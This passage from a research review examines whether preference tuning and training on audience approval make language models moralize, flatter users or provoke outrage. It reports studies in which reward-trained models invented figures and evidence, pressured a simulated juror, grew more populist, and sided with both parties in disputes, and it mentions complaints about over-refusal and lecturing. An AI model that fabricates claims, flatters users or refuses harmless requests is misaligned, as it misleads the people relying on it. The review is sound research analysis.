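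A reward model may also apply a preference too widely. Movva and colleagues warn that one trained on Community Alignment could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it. The same could happen with moral judgment. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs in which the ethical answer lost because it was off topic might penalize the condemnation of the prison guards, even though the user had requested it. Raters' dislike of lectures could then produce a model that avoids moral questions.

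Looking inside a reward model can show what it has learned. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a sum of separate contributions. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a Llama 3 language model, then fixed its features and trained a reward model on top of them with an existing preference dataset:

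reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + wₙzₙ

Each z is how strongly a feature is active in the answer, and each w is the weight the reward model learned for it. A positive weight raises the score whenever the feature is active. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than the other reward models in the comparison, so making the score readable didn't make it worse.

The reward model learned a positive weight for a feature labeled "ethical considerations" and negative weights for two labeled "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice". GPT-4o wrote these labels, and the features activate on a wider range of texts than the labels describe, so the weights may not mean that the model rewards moralizing and penalizes insults.

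Zhang and colleagues give three examples for the ethics feature. One invites the user to ask more questions, and another warns against asking for sensitive information by email. Only the third sounds like moralizing. It redirects the user by asking, "how about we discuss ways to promote equality and respect for everyone?" The feature may represent the polite, careful manner of a typical assistant, with moral redirection as one part of it. If so, training could make such redirections more common as a side effect of rewarding politeness.

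The examples for the offensive feature include a joke about sausages and advice on living under an alias. None of them expresses anger at a wrongdoer, so the negative weight doesn't show how the reward model would score the campaign speech. We can't convert the weights into win rates either, because a feature's effect also depends on how strongly it is active.

*One Bias After Another*, a March 2026 study, reports that reward models systematically favor or penalize answers that resemble the writing style of particular language models. If a favored style happens to include moral asides, training could make them more common even if neither the raters nor the reward model favored the asides themselves.

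Developers who use a language model as a judge may get stronger biases than from people. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo rated the same pairs as the human raters and favored broadly the same traits, but more strongly. For formal language, the strength was 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the humans. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules than people do. They don't report a similar gap for moral content, so we can't tell whether an AI judge would reward lectures more than humans do.

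### What the pairs don't contain

Ratings can reveal a preference for a trait only if the answers differ in that trait. If neither answer in any pair expresses outrage, the ratings can't show whether people would reward it. Movva and colleagues call the differences between answers in a dataset its "measurable preferences", and the differences that predict raters' choices its "expressed preferences".

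The Bradley-Terry formula makes this precise. Suppose that an answer's reward is

r = w × (amount of outrage) + everything else

The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' rewards, so if both answers contain the same amount of outrage, or none, the term with w cancels. A reward model with a large positive w then fits the ratings exactly as well as one with a large negative w.

If the language model produces an outraged answer during training, the reward model will still score it by generalizing from other answers. It might score outrage like rudeness, which MultiPref and PRISM raters disliked, or like confidence, which they favored. The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes such answers rarer but doesn't correct their scores.

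Researchers need about 800 pairs that differ in outrage to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. If one pair in 200 differs in outrage, they need a dataset of about 160,000 pairs. They could therefore miss a preference for outrage in most of these datasets, even if it were as strong as the preference for moral reproaches in the earlier tuning example.

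The two methods could also miss outrage that is present. Movva and colleagues use only 32 features per dataset, which leaves little room for outrage, which is rare. Both methods classify the wording of an answer, not the reader's reaction to it, so they could miss an answer like the Harbour Party post.

The public ratings therefore don't settle whether the second premise holds for provoking outrage. The clearest evidence against it comes from PRISM, where raters slightly preferred answers that avoided inflammatory language on contested topics. The Chatbot Arena results are evidence for it, but requests for roasts and a dislike of refusals could explain them. None of this shows how partisans would rate an answer that attacks their opponents, the case most like sharing on social media.

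Developers can create the missing comparisons by asking a model for answers that differ in the way they want to test. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM sampled answers from many models, which differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment asked one model for answers reflecting diverse values and got differences in content. To test outrage, developers could ask a model for a calm and an indignant version of the same political answer and let people from both parties choose between them.

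## Do tuned assistants moralize more than the models they start from?

If raters dislike lectures on practical questions, preference tuning should make assistants lecture less than the models they start from, at least on those questions. Many users have had the opposite impression, and in 2023 and 2024 they often complained that chatbots refused harmless requests and lectured them. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish guidelines instructing their models not to lecture.

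If a released assistant rarely lectures, those guidelines make it hard to tell why. Raters may have disliked lectures, or the developer may have noticed the problem and trained it away. Comparing one model before and after tuning, on the same prompts, avoids this difficulty. The study that comes closest to this for moral language used an AI judge instead of human raters.

### A model trained to win moral arguments

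In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), all at Google DeepMind, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue better about moral dilemmas. They hoped it would also judge better as a result.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 candidates and translated each into logical statements. A solver program then kept the 156 in which a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both, so that a compromise couldn't resolve them. Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, each telling the model to resolve it through a different theory (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory), for a total of 780 prompts.

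For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then judged them itself. It compared all 28 pairs, each in both orders, using 15 criteria such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the tone suits the issue. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into a score s for each answer, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties:

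P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + ν × exp(s(B)))

Here ν is a number above 1 that allows for ties. With ν at 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%. The reward was this score minus a penalty for answers longer than the others in their group.

The model went through the full set of prompts twice, and the researchers compared its second answer to each prompt with its first. Its use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations. It also used "because" less and "thus" more, so it justified its claims less and derived obligations from them more. In a second-round answer about a state execution, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this style, marked by "must", "should" and direct verdicts, a prescriptive register.

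"Must" and "should" became more common under all five moral theories. The increase ranged from 24% with Kantian ethics, the theory most concerned with duty, to 49% with care ethics.

The reward explains much of the change. Among answers to the same prompt, those with more "must" and "should" tended to score higher, and the reward favored these words more than any other stylistic feature the team measured. The judge model had been instructed not to let writing style influence its scores beyond what the criteria required. No criterion required these words, so the preference came from how the model applied the criteria.

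### How much of the change is moralizing?

Most of the increase in "must" and "should" accompanied longer answers. During training, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. Controlling for length reduces the rise in these words from 1.01 standard deviations to 0.26. The smaller figure may understate the change, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suspect that the new style was one reason the answers grew. The length penalty couldn't prevent this growth because it compared each answer only with the seven others in its group, so all eight could grow together without any of them losing reward.

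"Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, except under Kantian prompts, where their use fell by 13%. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the model prescribed more without becoming dogmatic, but longer answers would also contain more of these words.

The rise of 1.01 also leaves out any change that came before the model's first answer to a prompt. For most prompts, the model had already learned from other prompts by then, so the figure doesn't compare it with the starting model.

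A more basic problem is that the prompts called for a moral verdict, "a clear, principled, and justified recommendation" on what the character should do. Answering such a request with "must" isn't moralizing in the sense used here, and neither was the assistant's condemnation of the prison guards. The study shows that rewarding good arguments can make a model sound more certain about right and wrong when someone asks for a moral judgment, but not that the model would offer one unasked, such as by telling people to fly less when they ask about fares.

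We also can't assume that human raters would have rewarded the same words. The team tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had already rated. It left a third of the pairs undecided, mostly because its choice changed with the order of the two arguments. On the rest, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93% where people strongly preferred one argument and 55%, little better than guessing, where they were nearly indifferent. No person rated the trained model's arguments. Because the model always judged itself, the researchers can't tell whether training with another judge would have produced the same style.

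The experiment was small, with one size of model and 156 dilemmas from four Western novels. But two variants of the training increased the use of "must" and "should" by almost the same amount, 0.99 and 1.02 standard deviations. One variant replaced the literary dilemmas with invented ones, so the model probably didn't pick up its tone from nineteenth-century novels.

### Firmer verdicts for whoever is asking

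De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the trained model with its starting model on three existing benchmarks. *ELEPHANT* has 1,391 posts by people seeking everyday advice, each in its original version and in one that flips the perspective. *MoralChoice* requires a choice between two actions, and *MORABLES* requires identifying the moral of a fable. The last column of the table gives results for the starting model without this training but with four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

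| What the model did | Starting model | Trained model | Starting model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous case when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
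| Picked the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training made the model much more direct, and reordering the options was less likely to change its answer. But its judgment was no more independent of the user, and it did slightly worse at understanding fables. The figures for hedging and framing are the least certain, because each model scored its own answers. When a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, hedging still fell with training, from 11.2% to 0.6%, and accepted framings still rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%. These levels differ widely from the self-scored ones.

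The second row shows what happens when both sides of a dispute consult the model, as the angry tenant and her landlord might. In nearly half of the disputes, the starting model told both sides that they were in the right. The trained model did so almost as often, but hedged less. If it behaved this way with the tenant, it would be about as likely as before to take her side, but more likely to do so without hedging.

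The researchers suggest that this combination arises because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts has to reason from some premises, and the user has just supplied the easiest ones to find. They haven't tested this explanation, but the last column fits it. The four examples nearly eliminated hedging, and the share of accepted framings rose to 29%. The examples also cut siding with the narrator from 45.3% to 26.8%, which none of the training runs achieved.

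A model that sides with users in this way could lecture them less and still provoke more outrage at other people. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* in which even one exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict.

### Hostility before and after tuning

Researchers have compared many more models on hostility toward out-groups. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77, including early versions of many current families. The team included Rathje and van der Linden, who had worked on the 2021 study of out-group language. They had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", then used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

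A model counted as hostile to out-groups if its "They are" sentences were more often negative than its "We are" sentences. The table gives the difference in odds and the corresponding figure for favoring the in-group.

| Who wrote the sentences | "We are" positive | "They are" negative |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the opening words | +93% | +115% |
| People, in web text used to train models | +68% | +70% |
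| Models, in real conversations | +80% | +57% |
| Users, in the same conversations | +86% | +158% |

At +115%, a model with 20% negative "We are" sentences would have about 35% negative "They are" sentences.

Most of the models in the first row were base models, which are trained only to predict text. When Hu and colleagues compared base models with preference-tuned ones from the same families, such as Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, the tuned models tended to show less hostility to out-groups and less favoritism toward in-groups. If raters rewarded the kind of language that spreads on Twitter, tuning should have increased hostility.

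Some of the apparent effect of preference tuning may, however, come from a difference in prompts. Chat models often give repetitive answers when asked to continue "They are", so the researchers gave the preference-tuned models a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web. Only a few models could handle both versions. The longer prompt sharply reduced hostility in one of them, J2-Jumbo-Instruct, and increased it in another, Google's text-bison.

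The figures from real conversations don't depend on either prompt. They come from large public collections of chats, mostly with tuned assistants such as ChatGPT. In these chats, the models were much less negative about "them" than their users were. But the models were still more negative about "them" than about "us", so tuning had not made the models neutral.

The measure is also crude. "They" may not refer to a rival group, and one published example, "They are in the business of collecting a fee for doing research for you", expresses no hostility. A negative sentence about a group also won't necessarily anger a reader. These results therefore count against the idea that tuning makes models more hostile in general, but they don't show how a tuned model would write the campaign speech for the candidate's aide.

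### Moral vocabulary in arguments and chats

Other researchers have compared models with people. In an early example, *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalyzed an experiment by Anthropic. People and Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, had written short arguments on 56 claims, including one about whether companies should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Carrasco-Farré counted moral words with a dictionary. The model's arguments averaged 12.09, 22% more than the human average of 9.91. The model's and the human arguments were practically identical in emotional tone, at 1.00 and 0.98 on a scale where zero is neutral.

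So the model's arguments were more moral but no more emotional, and emotion was what seemed to matter for retweets in the 2017 study. The words Claude used far more often than people did included "suffering" and "harms", but also "dignity", "integrity", "protect" and "helps", which don't express outrage. However, the tone score adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so an argument full of both would score near zero even if it expressed strong feelings.

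The difference in moral words is less certain than it looks. The analysis has 672 entries for the model, three times the 224 arguments expected from 56 claims and four prompt styles, and every published word count is a multiple of three. Most likely, each argument was entered three times, once for each person who read it. That wouldn't affect the averages, but it would make the confidence interval too narrow. Correcting for the repetition widens the interval for the difference from 1.4–2.9 to about 0.9–3.5, which still excludes zero.

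All these arguments were attempts to persuade, and they contained more moral vocabulary than human arguments even when the prompt asked for logical reasoning. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, criticizes earlier work for relying on explicit instructions to persuade, since most users don't ask an assistant to change their minds.

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, looked at ordinary use instead. They had a language model score every message in 15,881 ChatGPT conversations for five kinds of moral content: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. ChatGPT's messages scored higher than its users' messages on all five, with the largest gaps for loyalty and authority. In a comparison set of conversations between two people, the partners scored about the same as each other. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that models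 position themselves as moral authorities.

The evidence doesn't quite support that. In the comparison set, two people chatted as equals about shared topics, whereas people who use ChatGPT often want it to write something for them. ChatGPT's messages were about twice as long as its users' messages. Someone who types "write a eulogy for my sergeant" has written almost nothing about loyalty or authority, but will get several paragraphs about both. The scores measure how much moral content a message has, not whether the user wanted it.

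Mitiaeva and Xiao also report that newer models were less morally assertive than older ones, in data running from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI may have been training its models to lecture less, or people may have begun to use ChatGPT for different tasks.

### What released models do

*Feedback Forensics*, which measured what raters reward, also measures how released models differ. Findeis and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared each answer with GPT-4o's. They used the same measure of strength as for raters, which here is the share of prompts on which a model showed more of a trait than GPT-4o, minus the share on which it showed less.

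| Model | Wordier than GPT-4o | More ethical considerations than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.85 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.11 |

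The models' responses differ much more in length than in ethical content. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the top of the range, added more ethical considerations than GPT-4o only slightly more often than it added fewer. Even these small differences seem mostly due to length, since the two columns correlate at about 0.91.

The labels in the table come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which might favor its own family. When Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same answers, the scores for ethical considerations ran from −0.12 to +0.12, with the same two models at the extremes.

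Every model scored between 0.00 and 0.01 for reinforcing the user's anger, with both labelers. Scores for offensiveness were just as low. Scores for agreeing with the user ranged from −0.03 to +0.09, so by this measure the later models side with users about as often as GPT-4o did.

As with the ratings, a score near zero can also mean that a trait rarely came up. That is the more likely explanation for anger, because the researchers had removed offensive prompts and few people use Chatbot Arena in the middle of a dispute. The same filter probably removed some of the borderline requests that are most likely to provoke a lecture.

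These scores also can't show whether tuned assistants moralize more than the models they start from, because they compare each model with GPT-4o, which is itself a tuned assistant. If tuning had made all of these models equally preachy, every score in the last column would still be close to zero. The comparison does show that three competing companies, with different raters and different written rules, have ended up with assistants that bring up ethics about equally often on ordinary questions. The table shows no trend toward bringing up ethics more often within the Gemini or GPT families, though its newest models have since been superseded.

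### Where lectures might come from

An assistant that lectures could have learned to do so from its raters' preferences, from written principles or from safety data, which are examples and ratings that teach a model to handle dangerous requests. The ratings of practical questions already suggested that safety data is a more likely source than raters who like lectures. A model trained on safety data might, for example, warn about violence when a user asks how to kill a frozen program. The 2023 and 2024 complaints about refusals fit this explanation, but none of the studies above compared models tuned with and without safety data.

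Written principles can increase or reduce moralizing. A rule against lecturing should reduce it, but a principle can also have unintended effects. For example, the DeepMind judge applied 15 sensible criteria for a good argument, and this taught the model to write "must".

To separate these sources, researchers have to change one at a time. Hu and colleagues did this for hostility by training several older base models to imitate tweets by American partisans, which involves no ratings. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher when it began with "They are" than with "We are". Afterwards they were 550% higher. The researchers then repeated the training on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after removing every tweet sentence that was positive about "us" or negative about "them". This model was about as hostile as the original GPT-2, or less so. Models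 can become much more hostile just by imitating hostile text, without being rewarded for it.

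## What models learn when trained on an audience's approval

Hu and colleagues had models imitate partisan tweets regardless of the tweets' popularity. Developers can also train a model on whichever of its own texts an audience prefers, which is closer to how Twitter users learn from likes. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with simulated customers, voters and social media users. They reported that as the models won more approval, the models became more deceptive and more populist.

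### Speeches for simulated voters

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the election task, the model read the biography of a real candidate for Congress and wrote two one-paragraph campaign speeches. Its instructions were to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters then read both speeches, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all the voters, using character descriptions. The two descriptions printed in the paper are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

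El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the votes. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing speech and trained the model to imitate the one that the majority chose. In what they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict each voter's comments on the two speeches. These comments may show which part of a speech worked.

Training used 1,024 candidates and testing used another 1,024. The trained models narrowly beat their untrained versions. Qwen won 52.4% of the votes after rejection fine-tuning and 53.0% after text feedback, and Llama won 54.2% and 54.9%.

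GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked every speech for populist rhetoric. The table shows how often it found some.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the majority's choice | Trained on the choice and the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

El and Zou illustrate the change with three speeches for the same candidate. The untrained model called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", without naming anyone who threatened it. After either kind of training, the model wrote a speech opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

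This is a clear example of out-group language, and it accuses the out-group of a serious wrong. But the check was for "charged populist language", such as "take back" and "fight for the people". A speech that promises to fight for the people counts even if it attacks nobody, and the check might miss an attack on the other party that uses different words. The figures in the table therefore don't measure how often training added attacks on opponents.

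The biographies are also campaign material, and some are already combative. In one that El and Zou print, the candidate promises to fight regulations "that are crushing small businesses". They don't print the biography used for the "radical progressive left" speeches, so the phrase may have come from the candidate.

### Testing the rise in populism

Qwen's rise from 26.7% to 30.0% amounts to 34 more populist speeches out of 1,024. If we treat the two sets of speeches as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

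√(0.267 × 0.733 / 1024 + 0.300 × 0.700 / 1024) ≈ 0.020

The rise of 3.3 percentage points is then about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The larger of Llama's rises, 2.0 points, is about one standard error.

A paired comparison could be more sensitive, because both versions of a model wrote about the same candidates. It would count only candidates for whom one version's speech was populist and the other's wasn't. Qwen's rise would pass the threshold if there were fewer than about 300 such candidates. We would expect about 420 if the two versions' speeches were unrelated. El and Zou don't report how many there were.

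The results varied little over the three reported runs, which repeated only GPT-4o's check, not the training. For the untrained Qwen, the three rates were 26.5%, 26.5% and 27.0%. The average rise in populism is about seven standard deviations of this variation, but that doesn't show how much the rise would vary if the models were trained again.

The appendix gives a better idea of how much the rate can vary by chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The untrained Llama's rate was 20.9% with this audience, compared with 23.0% in the first experiment. The speechwriter's instructions contain nothing about the audience, so the audience can't explain the difference. This 2.1-point difference without training is slightly larger than either of Llama's increases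 in the table.

However, the second audience also provides the best evidence that the effect is real. Llama's rate rose from 20.9% to 23.9% with rejection fine-tuning and to 24.4% with text feedback, and the larger rise is 1.9 standard errors. With the same two methods, Qwen's rate rose by 24.5% and 21.7% of its starting value, about twice as much as with the first audience. The 24.5% rise is about three standard errors if Qwen's starting rate was between 22% and 27%.

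Populism rose for both models, with both audiences and under both training methods. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even though most of the individual rises are weak evidence. The size of the rises is much less certain, because El and Zou report only one training run for each combination, and another run might have given noticeably different results.

### How strongly did the voters prefer populism?

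El and Zou don't report how often a populist speech beat one that wasn't populist, but we can estimate it. Suppose a fraction p of the speeches are populist, and a populist speech beats a non-populist one with probability w. Among the winning speeches, the populist fraction is

p + p × (1 − p) × (2w − 1)

If the trained model reproduced this fraction exactly, populist speeches would have to win about 58% of the time for Qwen to rise to 30.0%, and about 56% of the time for Llama to rise to 25.0%. These are mild preferences, similar to the 55% in the earlier example of a moral reproach.

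Choosing between only two speeches also limits the effect of a single round of training. Even if populist speeches always won, Qwen's rate would reach only 46%. But a campaign could repeat the process, using the trained model to write the next set of speeches. If populist speeches kept winning 58% of the time, five rounds would take Qwen from 27% to about 45%. This assumes that the voters don't tire of populism as it becomes more common, though real voters might.

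### Votes, invented numbers and shoppers

El and Zou summarize the election results by pairing a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. In the run where Qwen's populist rhetoric rose by 12.5%, its vote share rose by only 2.4 points. Larger gains in votes also didn't always come with larger increases in populism. Text feedback raised Qwen's vote share more than rejection fine-tuning did, but increased its populist rhetoric slightly less.

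The social media task is closest to the argument about sharing. The models wrote posts about news articles, and the simulated users chose which of two posts they would like. El and Zou checked these posts for invented numbers and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. They didn't check for moral-emotional language, out-group language or outrage, so the task can't show whether the models learned any of these from likes.

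The clearest effect in the study was on invented numbers. After training with text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts with a figure that wasn't in the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49, a difference of about four standard errors. El and Zou call this disinformation. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so competing for likes didn't consistently make models less accurate. The reported 16% rise in encouragement of harmful acts is a change from about 16 posts to 19.

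Real people took part only in the sales task. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products in total. Llama wrote one pitch in each pair before training with text feedback and the other afterward. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The published significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If one pitch in a pair was obviously better, people would tend to choose it, and the evidence would be weaker than it looks.

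El and Zou's study suggests that training on simulated approval can make a model's campaign speeches somewhat more populist. It doesn't show that the speeches provoke outrage or that real voters would have chosen them, because they didn't measure anyone's anger and no real person compared the speeches.

### Simulated readers and real ones

In these experiments, everything the models learned about voters came from GPT-4o-mini, and real voters may have different tastes. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used Upworthy's randomized headline experiments to test how well language models predict real readers' choices.

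Jung and An gave each model pairs of headlines for the same article and asked which one readers would click. A version of Qwen3-8B without assistant training was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time. A panel of eight personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 did little better than Opus alone, scoring 71.0% against 70.2% on a subset of the pairs. When they trained the same small Qwen model on the click records, its accuracy rose to 86.5%.

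The simulated readers also made systematic mistakes. The untrained Qwen tended to choose headlines with question marks, but real readers clicked on those less. A model trained to write headlines that this simulated reader chooses would learn to ask questions, and would lose clicks. Similarly, a model trained on simulated voters' approval could learn to be more populist than real voters like, if the simulated voters like populism more than real ones do.

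Jung and An compared seven features of headlines, including question marks, digits and length, but none concerned morality or groups. *Polarization by Default* (2026) found that when language models chose which social media posts to recommend, they favored posts that were more polarized than the pool they were choosing from. This happened on X, Reddit and Bluesky, and the effect was relatively strong even with a neutral prompt. If GPT-4o-mini has a similar bias, some of the populism in El and Zou's speeches may come from the simulator, although recommending a post is a different task from voting for a candidate.

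### Training on real likes and clicks

Developers can use records of what people liked or clicked instead of simulating their tastes. For *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected 226,775 Brazilian videos about climate and 2.8 million comments. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B to imitate the most-liked 10% of a set of comments and another to imitate randomly chosen comments.

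The team estimated each new comment's popularity from the likes on the most similar real comment, because nobody had read the new comments on YouTube. By this measure, comments from the model trained on popular examples would get 7.25 likes on average, compared with 2.20 for the other model. When the team averaged over two to five similar comments instead of one, the estimate was about 2 to 3.2 times as high for the model trained on popular examples.

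This is weak evidence that readers would like the comments. A real comment may have many likes because it appeared early or under a popular video, and a new comment with similar wording wouldn't have that advantage. The matches were also looser for the model trained on popular comments, with an average similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.89, so its estimate is less reliable.

Dong and colleagues found that videos with moral appeals got 2.1% more likes on average, the largest increase among the ten persuasion strategies they studied. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) found that language condemning others predicted likes and comments on YouTube in South Korea and the United States. A model that imitates popular comments might therefore learn to moralize, but Dong and colleagues did not measure moral appeals in the generated comments.

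The team also trained models on comments that denied climate change. The estimate was 2.37 likes for models trained on extreme denial and 1.91 for those trained on ordinary denial. More extreme rhetoric may have made denial comments more popular, but a model trained on comments that accepted climate change had a higher estimate than either, at 3.23 likes.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes a test on real audiences in which Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two models that suggested wordings for their ads. One model was trained only to imitate selected examples, while the other, AdLlama, was also trained on clicks. Over ten weeks in 2024, advertisers with AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a range of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase.

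The number of times Facebook showed the ads didn't change significantly, so the extra clicks don't seem to come from more exposure. Advertisers could also reject any suggestion, and so could remove wording that might embarrass them. They used more variations of their ads with AdLlama, an average of about 19.9 compared with 16.8.

The experiment shows that training on clicks can change how real audiences behave, but the researchers didn't measure moral or out-group language, and most ads have no opposing party to attack. *Beyond Quality* (2025) describes a similar system for ad headlines, with a reward model that learned to distinguish the third of headlines with the highest click rates from the third with the lowest. The system also rewarded variety and quality as judged by people, but it had no separate reward or penalty for moral language.

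### Training to change minds

Political campaigns often want to persuade people who disagree, which is different from pleasing supporters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In their experiments on political conversations with language models, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation.

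Researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. During new conversations, the language model generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For open models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. For models that companies had already tuned extensively, the gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

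With open models, the selected replies contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies became more moral-emotional or more hostile to an out-group.

A separate comparison of prompts provides some indirect evidence. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction. If these results carry over to training, rewarding a model for changing minds should lead it to use more factual claims, including false ones, rather than more moral argument. But moral reframing is an attempt to find common ground, so this result is only weak evidence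 about how persuasive outrage would have been.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, a method close to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning. This didn't clearly make the models more persuasive, and it increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. So imitating persuasive conversations doesn't always make a model less honest.

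The closest follow-up to El and Zou's work, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), used stronger training and found larger effects. It trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another Qwen model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

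When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Invented evidence also increased, from about one false claim per case to more than six. An AI judge could check claims against the fixed list of evidence that came with each case. The judge was the same model that played the juror, so its mistakes may not be independent of the juror's preferences.

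The reward also favored what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. For example, the prosecutor wrote, "I urge you to update your belief". This resembles the prescriptive tone of the model that Google DeepMind trained on moral dilemmas. But the prosecutor is pressing the juror to accept a conclusion, not giving an unwanted moral lesson, so it isn't quite moralizing.

Logical appeals, like invented evidence, were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of manipulation, including threats and social punishment, but reported no separate measure of outrage or hostility toward groups. The prosecutors' transcripts would be a good place to look for these, because a prosecutor's job is to accuse someone.

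### An audience that already agrees

The out-group effect among human users was strongest when politicians addressed their own followers, and none of these experiments trained a model on such an audience. El and Zou's demographic profiles didn't include a political party, and the film characters in their printed examples had no party either. The British participants discussed positions from both left and right, and Facebook's ads went to consumers. A model would get less approval for attacking a party from any of these audiences than from the party's opponents.

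Ordinary users could create a partisan audience by choosing different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a simulation in which people choose between models and each model learns from its own users' feedback. To check that political sorting causes the models to diverge, the researchers also ran one version that shuffled feedback between users and another that gave every model the same average feedback. In a related experiment, people chose the same model again 71% of the time.

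A small change to El and Zou's experiment would make it a direct test. Researchers could recruit real members of one party to choose between the speeches, train one model on their choices and another on choices from a politically mixed group, and count attacks on the other party before and after training. They could also ask members of both parties how angry each speech made them, to see whether training had produced more outrage or only more slogans.

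## How to measure a shift toward moralizing or outrage

To learn whether tuning has made a model preachier or more inflammatory, researchers need a measure that detects those changes and little else. El and Zou's check for populist phrases, for example, couldn't distinguish an attack on the other party from a promise to fight for the people. Researchers can use word lists, trained classifiers, language-model judges, reader ratings, or measurements of a model's internal activity.

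### Word lists

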